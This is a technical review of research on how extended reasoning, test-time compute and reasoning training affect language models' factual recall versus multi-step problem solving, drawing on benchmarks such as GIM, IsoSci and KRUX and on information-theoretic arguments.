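Thinking longer helps more when a model can look things up. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which asks for hard-to-find information. With a search tool, more test-time compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. They also derived a mathematical limit on how much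 a model can gain without outside information.

### Gains by type of problem

The flat results on factual questions would be less informative if longer thinking had stopped helping on all tasks. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested whether it still helps on a broader range of problems. Its benchmark, from Meta, has 820 original problems that use widely accessible knowledge but require combining several kinds of reasoning. One is a river-crossing puzzle with extra weight limits. Another asks where a meeting took place, based on a letter dated 1955 that includes a ZIP code, although ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963.

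Patel and colleagues ran 11 models at several thinking levels and estimated the ability of each model at each level. They used an extension of the Rasch model in which, apart from random error,

$$\text{log-odds}(p_{ijk}) = a_j(\theta_i - b_j) + \gamma_k.$$

Here *p* is the score that grading model *k* gives to test-taker *i* on problem *j*, with partial credit allowed. The test-taker's ability is *θ*, the problem's difficulty is *b*, and *a* measures how sharply the problem separates strong from weak models. The last term, *γ*, corrects for lenient or strict grading. Abilities are in logits, the unit of log-odds. On a typical problem with *a* near 1, an ability gain of 0.26 logits raises the expected score from 50% to about 56%, and a gain of 0.12 raises it to 53%.

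From medium to high effort, models gained an average of 0.26 logits on logical problems and 0.22 on quantitative ones, but only about 0.12 on problems that mainly test world knowledge. The pattern was similar for the whole increase from low to high effort when Patel and colleagues used narrower labels:

| Label | Gain from low to high effort, in logits |
|---|---|
| Temporal reasoning | 0.81 |
| Lateral thinking | 0.72 |
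| Planning | 0.69 |
| Puzzles | 0.67 |
| Web search | 0.37 |
| Chemistry | 0.35 |
| Science | 0.35 |
| Biology | 0.34 |
| Geography | 0.33 |

The knowledge-related labels gained about half as much as the reasoning-related ones. Easy questions don't explain the smaller gain, at least for the broad categories, because the world-knowledge problems were among the hardest on average. Patel and colleagues measure gains in logits, so the result doesn't depend on the use of percentage points.

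However, these are not mainly science problems, and the chemistry and biology rows are weak evidence about specialist recall. Problem writers were not allowed to require obscure facts or deep expertise, so a typical "biology" problem tests reasoning about familiar biology. Problems have nearly eight category labels each on average, so the categories overlap heavily, and some cover only a few dozen problems. Whole-benchmark scores have a margin of error of about 0.05 logits, and the margin for a single category must be wider.

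Diminishing returns also appear in problems that don't mainly test knowledge. Spatial and intuitive problems gained the most when effort rose from low to medium (0.42 logits), but they gained about as little as world knowledge problems when it rose from medium to high. Images may be part of the reason, since 60% of the spatial problems include one and problems with images gained less from this second increase. A small gain from extra thinking is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a question tests recall.

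Across all the problems, raising effort from low to high improved six of the models by roughly 0.6 to 0.9 logits. Gemma 4 31B, which Patel and colleagues tested with thinking off and at medium, improved by about 1.0. The first stretch of thinking may therefore matter most here too, but unlike on SimpleQA, further thinking still helped a lot. GPT-5.4 Pro, however, gained almost nothing (0.01 logits) from going from "high" to "X-High".

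### Budgets of millions of tokens

A determined user could pay for much more thinking than any of these experiments allowed. In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a study of much larger budgets, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic between 5 million and 30 million tokens per task on five benchmarks. They also used earlier data from two cybersecurity tests with budgets of 50 million and 100 million tokens.

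These budgets include everything the model reads and writes, including its thinking. A larger budget let the model submit another answer, up to 999 times, and on some benchmarks run more code. It didn't let the model think longer before each response, because that thinking had a fixed limit of 16,000 tokens. A run ended early if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

Each model was tested with and without feedback. With feedback, it was told after each submission whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, the answer's score. Without feedback, it was told only that the answer had been saved. The table shows the average gain in points when the budget was raised from the largest that earlier evaluations typically used to the new limit.

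| Benchmark | Content | Typical budget | New limit | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| HealthBench | Clinical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |
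| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the budget grew by a factor of 78 for Humanity's Last Exam but only 1.4 for TerminalBench. TerminalBench scores rose little in the table, but all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The same was true of all ten models on a set of hacking exercises, and of three of the five on a simulated attack on a computer network. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of the benchmark's problems.

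The most useful comparison is between Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, which both require specialist knowledge and which models answered without tools. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam kept improving far beyond its usual token budget, while every model's HealthBench score levelled off within 16,000 tokens. HealthBench scores may have levelled off because the benchmark depends more on knowledge that the models lack, but McFadyen and colleagues note that the grading or the set-up could also be responsible.

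Much of the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam came from trying many short answers. Later submissions added 25.2 points to the first submission's score with feedback and 9.3 without it. A model that knows its first answer is wrong can rule it out and try the next candidate, which raises the score even if the model reasons no better and recalls nothing new. The results combine factual questions with long problems, so the gain could have come from either.

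Even the 9.3-point gain without feedback doesn't clearly show that a user would get a better answer. McFadyen and colleagues gave a run full credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it, which is similar to pass@k. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models tended to keep a correct solution once they found one.

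Feedback of this kind is realistic for programming, where tests can check the code, but usually not for closed-book factual questions. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, feedback had no statistically clear effect on whether models eventually succeeded. It helped on SWE-Bench Pro and helped most on Humanity's Last Exam.

Newer models generally did better with large budgets. The six models were three successive releases from each of two companies, released between May 2025 and March 2026. On FrontierMath, the oldest two (Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5) levelled off early, while later models mostly kept improving as the budget grew. Later models also solved a larger share of the tasks on every benchmark in this part of the analysis, and on all except HealthBench they solved those tasks more consistently across runs.

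The improvement came less from efficiency, since newer models didn't use clearly fewer tokens to solve a task on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. They also gained less from splitting the same budget among ten independent runs. On FrontierMath, the three newest models solved fewer problems with the full budget split among ten runs than in one long run.

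## Experiments that supply or match the knowledge a problem needs

A model can score higher on science problems by recalling more facts or by using them better, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Two groups of researchers have tried to separate them by controlling the knowledge a problem needs. One group put relevant facts in the prompt, so the model didn't have to recall them. The other paired problems that take the same steps but draw on different facts.

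### Facts taken from a stronger model's working

Li and colleagues call their method KRUX. It works as follows:

1. Give a science question to a source model, such as DeepSeek-R1, and keep its working.
2. Have DeepSeek-R1 turn that working into a list of general facts, leaving out anything specific to the question.
3. Put the list in the prompt with the question, and give both to the model under test.
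4. Repeat with the list in five random orders and average the scores.

In an example from Li and colleagues' slides, the question is why an AC motor needs a variable voltage when its supply frequency varies. The correct option is that varying the voltage avoids saturation, the point at which the motor's iron core can carry hardly any more magnetic flux. One fact on the list is that induction motors need a constant ratio of voltage to frequency to work well, but a model that reads this still has to connect it to saturation.

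The models tested were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, before and after being trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. The solutions came from a collection of about 974,000, roughly half in mathematics and half in science and engineering. The table gives Qwen's scores on the full 448-question version of GPQA.

| Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA | With its own facts | With DeepSeek-R1's facts | Gain from facts, in points |
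|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 34.2% | 47.2% | 13.0 |
| After reasoning training | 40.8% | 54.5% | 13.7 |
| Gain from training, in points | 6.6 | 7.3 | |

"Its own facts" means a list extracted from the tested model's working, so the prompt has the same form in both columns without adding outside knowledge. The list made little difference to the untrained model, which scored 35.3% without one. The paper reports 40.8% for the trained model both with and without a list, so one figure may have been copied from the other, but another table gives 40.6% without a list.

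Qwen had the same list of DeepSeek-R1's facts before and after training, so the 7.3-point gain in that column should come mostly from better use of those facts, although the trained model may also have recalled others. The supplied facts helped about twice as much as training did, and they helped the trained model as much as the untrained one. In log-odds, the two gains are almost exactly additive (0.54 and 0.55 from facts, 0.28 and 0.29 from training). If training had worked mainly by helping Qwen recall the facts on the list, supplying the list should have helped less after training.

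On LAB-Bench, the test of practical biology, the facts mattered much more than the training:

| Qwen2.5-7B on LAB-Bench | With its own facts | With DeepSeek-R1's facts | Gain from facts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 30.9% | 41.4% | 10.5 |
| After reasoning training | 33.8% | 43.9% | 10.1 |
| Gain from training, in points | 2.9 | 2.5 | |

The gain from training may be due to chance. Li and colleagues average three kinds of LAB-Bench question with equal weight, and one kind has only 33 questions, all on cloning. Each cloning question is therefore worth about one point of the final score, so three could account for the whole gain. Training on only mathematics solutions didn't improve Qwen's LAB-Bench score (30.2% with its own facts and 41.2% with DeepSeek-R1's).

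The other results are less uniform. All figures in the next table are gains in percentage points, calculated in the same way.

| Model and test | From facts, before training | From facts, after training | From training, with own facts | From training, with DeepSeek-R1's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GPQA | 14.5 | 15.3 | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| Llama, LAB-Bench | 7.9 | 12.0 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 12.8 | 8.9 | 16.1 | 12.2 |
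| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 9.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 2.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that outside knowledge helps a small model more than reasoning training does. That holds for both models on GPQA and LAB-Bench, but not for Llama on MMLU-Pro, where the trained model scored 63.8% with its own facts and the untrained model scored 60.5% with facts from DeepSeek-R1. The two kinds of help also overlap on MMLU-Pro, since DeepSeek-R1's facts added about four points less after training than before it. Training may have already enabled the models to recall some of those facts.

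### Mathematics training and recall of science

Li and colleagues tested that explanation with the models they had trained only on mathematics. Competition math problems contain little chemistry or biology, but training on them still raised GPQA scores from 35.3% to 39.5% for Qwen and from 28.1% to 36.2% for Llama. Some of the gain presumably came from better calculation, but the researchers wanted to know whether the models had also become better at recalling science.

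The researchers first checked whether the training had added any of the facts. They extracted facts from the mathematics-trained models' reasoning and turned each one into a multiple-choice question, such as what causes hyperfine structure in a type of spectroscopy. On the facts from GPQA, Qwen answered 72.3% correctly before the mathematics training and 73.0% after, while Llama went from 70.9% to 68.9%. Scores on the facts from MMLU-Pro also barely changed, so the training doesn't seem to have taught the models the facts they were now mentioning.

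Each untrained model then received two lists of facts, one drawn from its own reasoning and one from the reasoning of its mathematics-trained version. Because the same untrained model read both lists, any difference in score had to come from their contents. Switching from its own list to the trained version's raised Qwen's score from 34.2% to 36.9% on GPQA and from 59.0% to 63.7% on MMLU-Pro. The same switch raised Llama's score from 47.7% to 53.9% on MMLU-Pro.

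Training on mathematics alone therefore improved which science facts a model recalled, without adding to the facts it knew. This agrees with the experiments that switched thinking on and off, where thinking helped models recall many facts they had already encoded. In all three cases, the recalled facts accounted for 51% to 59% of the training's total benefit. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the mathematics-trained Qwen scored 66.9% with its own facts, 7.9 points more than the untrained version. Giving the untrained version the trained model's list of facts raised its score by 4.6 points.

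These shares are rough. The GPQA gain of 2.7 points is only about 12 questions, and it is hard to reconcile with the GPQA table above, where training and supplied facts hardly overlapped. A list with more of the facts can also include unsound statements, such as the misleading one about lariats in the splicing question, which came from the mathematics-trained Qwen. The main doubt is whether these lists contain only facts.

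### Choosing the facts is part of the reasoning

While trying to solve the question, DeepSeek-R1 had already picked out the facts that seemed relevant. A biologist knows thousands of facts about RNA, and much of the difficulty of the splicing question is working out which ones matter. A model that receives nine relevant facts can skip that step. Some of the 13 points that Qwen gained from DeepSeek-R1's facts may therefore come from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

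The lists can also contain conclusions. Li and colleagues print three lists for the splicing question, whose answer is the R-loop. Qwen's list includes the statement that this kind of therapy doesn't involve R-loops, which is the answer. DeepSeek-R1's list includes the statements that R-loops aren't directly involved in splicing and that the polyA tail (a string of repeated units at the end of an RNA molecule) isn't involved in skipping a segment. A model that relies on that list only has to choose between the R-loop and the polyA tail.

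Li and colleagues inspected the lists from 100 samples of models' reasoning and report that none gave away an answer. The printed lists presumably passed this inspection too, so its standard may have been lenient. Li and colleagues also point out that models scored about the same with their own facts as with none. But this comparison can't detect leaked answers, because a model whose list contains its own earlier conclusion will tend to repeat it, right or wrong, and its score won't change.

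In another check, Li and colleagues mixed each question's facts with facts from five other questions in the same subject. On MMLU-Pro, the average gain across eight models fell from 8.5 points to 5.6. They take the remaining gain as evidence that the lists supply general knowledge, but the mixture still contained the matching facts, including any that gave the answer away. The drop of about a third suggests that careful selection accounts for part of the benefit, although a longer list may also be more distracting. Using Qwen3-30B or Gemini 3 Flash to extract the facts gave similar results, but those facts also came from DeepSeek-R1's working, so they could still give the answer away.

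A useful control would be a list of true facts from the right subject that DeepSeek-R1 hadn't selected for the question. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) tests something close to this. It takes questions a model got wrong and supplies a random fact, facts the model had used correctly, facts it had misapplied, or everything it had misapplied or left out. Supplying what was missing could correct the answer, but this requires someone to identify the missing facts, and a model working alone doesn't have that information.

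Even a good list of facts often isn't enough. The trained Qwen still got 45.5% of GPQA wrong when given DeepSeek-R1's facts. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) studied models that were given facts contradicting what they had stored. The models sometimes failed because they didn't use the new facts faithfully, and sometimes because their reasoning was flawed even when they had used all the facts correctly.

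In some tests, combining knowledge and reasoning helps more than the sum of their separate effects. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) uses questions that require a complete set of relevant items and then some operation on that set. Supplying the set or prompting for explicit reasoning helped only modestly, but doing both helped much more. This makes sense when a problem needs every fact and every step, because fixing one weakness still leaves the other, which can make the answer wrong. The GPQA results for Qwen, where the gains add up, may not carry over to long procedures of that kind.

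*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) supplies no facts and instead has a small model continue many times from the same point in a solution. If any continuation reaches the right answer, the paper attributes failures from that point to execution. Otherwise, it attributes them to knowledge. This method is practical, but it would label a long calculation that the model always gets wrong as a knowledge problem, and missing knowledge as an execution problem if one continuation guessed the right answer. The result also depends on how many continuations the researchers run.

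KRUX is also limited by its use of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which store far fewer facts than the leading models and so probably benefit more from a list of facts. GPT-5 or its successors might benefit less, but nobody has published the same two-by-two comparison for them.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions because imitation works better than reinforcement learning on small models. DeepSeek-R1 also supplied the lists of facts, so the science solutions may have taught Qwen some of what the lists contained. Reinforcement learning could have a different effect. General-Reasoner, which other researchers trained with reinforcement learning from a version of Qwen2.5-7B, scored 35.9% on GPQA without a list, barely above the ordinary Qwen. On LAB-Bench it scored 35.6%, slightly above the 33.8% that Qwen reached after imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions.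 Li and colleagues didn't test General-Reasoner with DeepSeek-R1's facts.

### Matched problems in different sciences

*IsoSci*, released in July 2026, takes the other approach. It contains 144 pairs of problems. The problems in each pair come from two different sciences and are meant to need the same sequence of steps but no knowledge in common. The researchers argue that if reasoning training or thinking improves the steps themselves, it should help with both problems, so an improvement on only one must lie in the knowledge for that science.

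One pair asks for the pressure of a gas and the acidity of a solution. For the gas, the solver recalls that pressure times volume equals the amount of gas times a constant times temperature, substitutes the figures and gets 1.0 atmosphere. For the acid, the solver recalls that

$$\text{pH} \approx -\log_{10}\sqrt{K_a C},$$

where *K*ₐ is the acid's dissociation constant and *C* its concentration, and gets 2.9. Both solutions go from formula to substitution to calculation. All the problems are short, with three to five steps.

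The researchers took problems from GPQA Diamond, SciBench and the science part of MMLU, and generated new ones for earth science. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a second problem to pair with each one. Three models judged whether the two problems in each pair used the same logic, required different knowledge, were equally difficult and were fully specified. A pair passed only if every model gave it at least 4 out of 5 on all four criteria. Two human experts rated a sample of 50 candidate pairs and mostly agreed with the models.

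However, some of the printed pairs are poor matches. In one pair, the solver must find the new speed of a liquid when its pipe widens from 2 to 3 centimetres in diameter. In the matching chemistry problem, the solver must find how fast a gas diffuses when the cross-sectional area grows from 4 to 6 square centimetres. The pipe problem requires squaring the diameters, and one of the wrong options is the result of forgetting to. The gas problem gives the areas directly, so solvers can't make that mistake.

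Another pair consists of two statistics exercises, one about oxygen intake and the other about salt solutions. Both need the same knowledge, although the design calls for different knowledge. The listed answer to the salt problem is also wrong. It is 0.6247, the same as for the oxygen problem, but the correct answer is about 0.878. This kind of error affects the main result because a model that solves the salt problem correctly gets no credit, so the pair can hardly ever show a gain on both problems.

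### How many double gains chance would produce

The researchers compared five reasoning configurations with conventional ones on two problems. They recorded a gain when the reasoning configuration solved a problem that the conventional one got wrong. They called a pair of configurations "knowledge-dependent" if it had a gain on only one problem, and "structure-invariant" if it had gains on both.

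| Comparison | Pairs with a gain on one problem | Pairs with a gain on both |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on and off | 17 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking on and off | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 63 | 6 |

Of the 69 pairs with any gain, 63 had a gain on only one problem. *IsoSci* therefore reports that 91.3% of gains depend on knowledge, and concludes that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve and apply facts on short problems. The 41 out of 43 figure comes from only the top three rows.

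This conclusion doesn't follow, because gains were rare. The 63 single gains and 6 double gains make 75 gains on individual problems. Five comparisons on 288 problems give 1,440 opportunities, so the chance of a gain on any one problem was about 5.2%. Suppose gains fell on problems completely at random, with probability *g* each. Among the pairs with any gain, the expected share with only one would be

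$$\frac{2g(1-g)}{2g(1-g)+g^2}=\frac{2(1-g)}{2-g}.$$

With *g* at 5.2%, this comes to 97%, so chance alone would put more pairs in the "knowledge" class than the researchers found. Most pairs would also fall in that class for a model whose steps had improved equally in every science, as long as each problem had only a small chance of changing from wrong to right. Even if half of all problems gained, chance alone would put 67% of pairs there.

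Taken at face value, the data point slightly the other way. If gains were random, both problems would gain in about two of the 720 pair comparisons (720 × 0.052²), but both gained in six. Allowing for the different rates of gain in the five comparisons raises the expected number to 2.3, and six or more would still occur by chance less than 3% of the time. When one problem in a pair gained, the other also gained 16% of the time, three times the overall rate.

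That is weak evidence that some improvements carry over from one science to another. Four of the six double gains come from one comparison, between QwQ-32B and a conventional model with more than twice as many parameters. Matched difficulty could also explain the excess. A model can't improve on problems it already solves, and rarely improves on those far too hard for it. Because the judges matched the problems in each pair for difficulty, a model is likely to have room to improve on both or on neither.

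In the comparisons that switch thinking on and off, there was hardly any improvement to explain. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had missed with thinking off, but missed 20 it had solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. Small differences between two attempts could produce changes like these even if thinking had no effect.

The set-up made it hard for thinking to help, because every model was told to think step by step and so wrote out its reasoning in both modes. The researchers read 20 pairs of responses and found that the final answers were about equally long in both modes. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash* page lists thinking only as "experimental", so turning it on may have changed little for Gemini.

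### o3-mini against GPT-4o-mini

The most surprising result in *IsoSci* is that o3-mini beat the conventional GPT-4o-mini by 19.2 points on GPQA Diamond but lost to it by 24.7 points on the matched problems and by 19.2 points on the science part of MMLU. The researchers infer that a reasoning model can be good at hard derivations but worse at retrieving ordinary knowledge. The results would strongly support such a trade-off if the scores were right.

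The scores for o3-mini look much too low. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code and results, has figures for both models:

| Test | GPT-4o-mini, *IsoSci* | o3-mini, *IsoSci* | GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI | o3-mini, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 36.9% | 56.1% | 40.2% | 74.9% |
| MMLU (science part only in *IsoSci*) | 79.2% | 60.0% | 82.0% | 85.9% |
| SciBench | 38.5% | 41.7% | | |
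| Matched problems | 61.5% | 36.8% | | |
| SimpleQA | | | 9.5% | 13.4% |

The two sources' scores differ by no more than about three points for GPT-4o-mini, but for o3-mini they differ by 19 points on GPQA and 26 on MMLU. Using only the science part of MMLU is unlikely to explain the MMLU gap, since it made little difference for GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI has an interest in good scores for its models, but Li and colleagues independently measured o3-mini at 82% to 85% on the science questions in MMLU-Pro, which is harder than MMLU.

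The results in *IsoSci* are also odd. o3-mini scored 65% on the physics questions in GPQA Diamond but only 44% on those in MMLU, which are far easier. Qwen3-32B scored 24% on GPQA Diamond with thinking off, no better than guessing, and 30% with thinking on. But Li and colleagues measured 56% on the full GPQA for Qwen3-8B, a model a quarter of the size.

The prompt is one possible cause, though an unnecessary instruction to "think step by step" is unlikely to lower a model's MMLU score by 26 points. OpenAI advises users not to give its o-series models this instruction, as The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* reported, and OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* says these models need different prompts from its GPT models.

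Lost responses are a more serious problem in general. The researchers limited each response to 8,192 tokens, and long thinking can use up that limit before the model reaches an answer. Of 10,926 requests, 2,518 (23%) returned no usable response, mostly because the model hit the limit. On SciBench, 28% of responses were lost with reasoning and 11% without.

The paper describes the lost responses as excluded, but its main scores seem to count them as wrong. When the researchers leave them out, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the matched problems rises from 37% to 54%. Any bias from the losses works against the reasoning mode, so it could hide a benefit from thinking. That makes the paper's finding of no benefit less informative, although the researchers argue that it makes the finding more credible.

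Even so, lost responses can't explain the reversal, because o3-mini lost only 12 of its 288 responses on the matched problems, which could account for at most 4 of the 24.7 points.

The program that extracted the answers is a more likely cause. It searched first for the words "Final Answer" in bold, then for a few other formats, and if it found none of them, it took a number from near the end of the response. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes guidance from OpenAI that its newer reasoning models avoid bold text and similar formatting by default. If o3-mini wrote its final answer in plain text, the program may have taken a number from the calculation instead of the letter of the chosen option.

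This would do the most harm where the working contains many numbers. That fits the MMLU results, where o3-mini trailed GPT-4o-mini by 28 points in physics, 22 in chemistry and only 7 in biology. The explanation is still a guess, because one version of the instructions in the paper shows the model the bold formatting it should use, and o3-mini may have copied it. Only the original responses could confirm the explanation or rule it out.

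GPT-4o-mini had an advantage on the matched problems too, because it was one of the three judges that selected them and may have favoured problems it understood well. The researchers checked the effect of removing Claude from the panel, but not of removing GPT-4o-mini. They report that without Claude the panel would have rejected one of the 144 pairs. Removing a judge cannot cause a rejection under the rule they describe, which requires every judge to approve, so they may have applied a different rule.

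OpenAI's own figures show no reversal. They put o3-mini 34.7 points ahead of GPT-4o-mini on GPQA, but only 3.9 points ahead on both MMLU and SimpleQA. In log-odds, the gains are 1.49 on GPQA, 0.29 on MMLU and 0.39 on SimpleQA. This pattern fits the usual account, which predicts a large gain on hard science problems and a small one on recall. However, the two models may not share a base model, so reasoning training may not be responsible for all of the gains.

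## Theoretical explanations of the uneven gains

Any explanation of the uneven gains has to account for why thinking helps models recall many facts but usually helps them more with mathematics and other multi-step problems. Two factors partly explain the difference: limits on the information a model has stored, and the way accuracy on each step compounds over a long problem. Researchers still disagree about what reinforcement learning changes inside a model.

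### A limit on what thinking can add

Zhao and colleagues found that longer thinking rarely improves recall, and they offer a mathematical explanation. They consider "arbitrary facts", such as an obscure person's birthday, which nobody could work out from other facts. In their formal definition, a question *c* has *m* possible answers, the correct answer *A* is equally likely to be any of them, and the answers to different questions are independent.

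They treat thinking as processing by a fixed model. A procedure sends queries to the trained model, each of which may depend on the model's earlier responses, and turns the resulting text into a final answer. A long chain of working fits this description, and so does taking the most common of many answers. The parameters don't change and no information comes in from outside, so the truth can affect the final answer only through what training left in the parameters:

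$$A \rightarrow \hat{p} \rightarrow T \rightarrow \hat{R}.$$

Here *p̂* is the trained model, *T* the text it produces and *R̂* the final answer. In a chain like this, no step can add information about *A*, a standard result called the data processing inequality. It follows that

$$I(A;\hat{R}\mid c) \le I(A;T\mid c) \le I(A;\hat{p}\mid c),$$

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In words, however long a model thinks, its final answer can't contain more information about the truth than its parameters did.

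Another standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{K+1}{\log_2 m},$$

where *K* is the information that the parameters hold about the answer, measured in bits.

If a model has stored nothing about a person's birthday, which has 365 possible answers, the formula limits its accuracy to about 12%. The limit is loose, because guessing would succeed only 0.3% of the time. With a million possible answers, the limit falls to 5%.

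Real facts are less arbitrary than the definition requires. A surname may suggest a birthplace, and Li points out that a founding year usually falls within a range of about 500 plausible years. Zhao and colleagues give a version of the limit for unequal probabilities, which is weaker when one answer is much more likely than the rest. The limit also rises if the model can consult an outside source, such as a search engine or a grader that marks the model's last answer right or wrong, as in some of the experiments with budgets of millions of tokens.

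This is consistent with the finding that thinking improves recall. The theorem limits what any amount of thinking can extract from the parameters, and a quick answer may extract much less than that. A model that can't name the tenth king of Nepal at once, but can after listing the kings in order, already had the information in its parameters. Zhao and colleagues call such questions "compute-limited" and questions whose answers the parameters barely contain "information-limited". They also note that a science question often has both components, because the solver must know a principle and then apply it. Thinking can help with the application even when it can't supply the principle.

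The theorem also helps explain why wrong answers increase when a model abstains less often. If the model's stored information lets it answer at most 45% of a set of questions correctly and it attempts 70% of the set, it must get at least 25% of the set wrong.

This explanation doesn't account for why the gains from thinking stop where they do. On WikiProfile, GPT-5 had encoded about 95% of the facts but still couldn't recall 12% of them with thinking on, so the gains stopped well short of the limit set by what it had encoded. No one can directly measure how much information a large model holds about a given fact, so flat accuracy at high effort could mean either that the information is missing or that the model is retrieving it poorly.

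An experiment could provide evidence against using the theorem to explain the flat results, but not against the theorem itself, which follows from its assumptions. Researchers could take the questions a model misses at high reasoning effort and, for each one, give the model the source text up to the missing answer. If the model could then fill in most of the answers, the information was in its parameters, and the theorem would not explain these failures.

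### How small improvements add up over many steps

Even a uniform improvement can produce uneven gains. Suppose a problem takes *n* steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each step right with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance of getting the first two right is *r* × *r*, and the chance of getting them all right is

$$P = r^n.$$

The table shows what happens when *r* rises from 0.90 to 0.98.

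| Steps | Solved at *r* = 0.90 | Solved at *r* = 0.98 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 98.0% | 8.0 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 72.9% | 94.1% | 21.2 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 81.7% | 46.8 | 2.12 |
| 20 | 12.2% | 66.8% | 54.6 | 2.67 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36.4% | 35.9 | 4.71 |

If recalling a fact takes one step and solving a physics problem takes ten, raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 98% adds 8 percentage points to the recall score and 47 to the physics score. The gain in points peaks at about 20 steps and then shrinks, because very long problems remain hard even at 98% per step. In log-odds, the ten-step gain is only about a quarter larger than the one-step gain. If the log-odds gain on short problems were much larger than the gain on recall, the difference would need another explanation.

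Ma and Hewitt's results allow a rough test. Switching on thinking in gpt-oss-20b raised its log-odds of answering trivia questions correctly by 0.60 and its score on competition mathematics from 25.9% to 80.9%. If each mathematics problem had ten equally hard steps, the model got about 87% of the steps right without thinking. Adding 0.60 to the log-odds of every step would raise the score to about 47%, and no other number of steps would bring it above 48%. So the mathematical steps must have improved more than recall did, unless forcing the model to skip its thinking hurt its mathematics unusually badly.

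For Olmo-3-7B-Think, the other model that gained clearly on both tests, the same calculation predicts a rise from 71.6% to about 82%. It reached 85.8%, so a uniform improvement could explain most of its gain.

The formula makes the strong assumption that steps succeed or fail independently. It fails when success on early steps makes success on later ones more likely, for example because the model has understood the problem. In the extreme case, all the steps succeed or fail together, so a ten-step problem behaves like a one-step problem, and raising *r* from 0.90 to 0.98 adds only 8 percentage points. Errors that spread from one step to the next don't undermine the formula, because if every step has to be right, the first error already makes the solution wrong.

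Models can also go back and correct mistakes. Suppose a model notices a wrong step with probability *d* and then tries that step once more. Its chance of getting the step right becomes

$$r' = r + (1-r)\,d\,r.$$

With *r* at 0.90 and *d* at 0.9, this comes to 0.981. A model that caught nine in ten of its errors could raise its success rate per step from 90% to 98% without doing better on the first try. If it caught only one in ten, the rate would rise only to 90.9%. The formula ignores false alarms, in which the model abandons a correct step.

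This difference may explain why mathematics gains more than recall. A model can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but it can often check a date only against the memory that produced it. There is some evidence that training encourages checking. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report on more efficient training methods from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes models that learned to backtrack and verify their own work during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

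Zhao and colleagues give an example in which checking didn't help. They asked gpt-oss-20b to name the main villain of a game released ten years before *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* by the same developer. The model wrongly dated *Wonderlands* to 2024, so it chose a game from 2014. It then "double-checked" its answer many times against details it had made up. At one point it wrote down the correct pair of years, 2012 and 2022, but rejected them.

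In a more elaborate theory, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) models problem-solving as a search that follows a random path through a network of learned skills. The paper derives several patterns from this model, including accuracy that rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Researchers had already observed these patterns, so reproducing them is a weak test of the theory.

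The compounding argument would be hard to defend if gains didn't depend on the number of steps. To test this, researchers could build problems with between one and 20 steps of the same kinds and compare the gains with those *r*ⁿ predicts. To test self-correction, they could remove the passages where a model checks its work and have it continue from there. If it did just as well, checking wouldn't be the reason for its gains.

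### Why rewards for correct answers teach few facts

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers gives a model at most one bit of information per attempt, because the only feedback is whether the final answer is right or wrong. An attempt can be thousands of tokens long, whereas a model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token. Thinking Machines estimates that a model therefore learns about a thousand times less information per token from reinforcement learning than from predicting text.

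In one experiment, the company trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gave it at most 320,000 bits, or one bit per attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained purely by reinforcement learning, made 5.3 million attempts and so received at most 5.3 million bits. Specifying a birth date within a span of 200 years takes about 16 bits, so 5.3 million bits could store about 330,000 birth dates, but only if every bit were used for that. In practice, the rewards mostly reflect whether the mathematical working succeeded.

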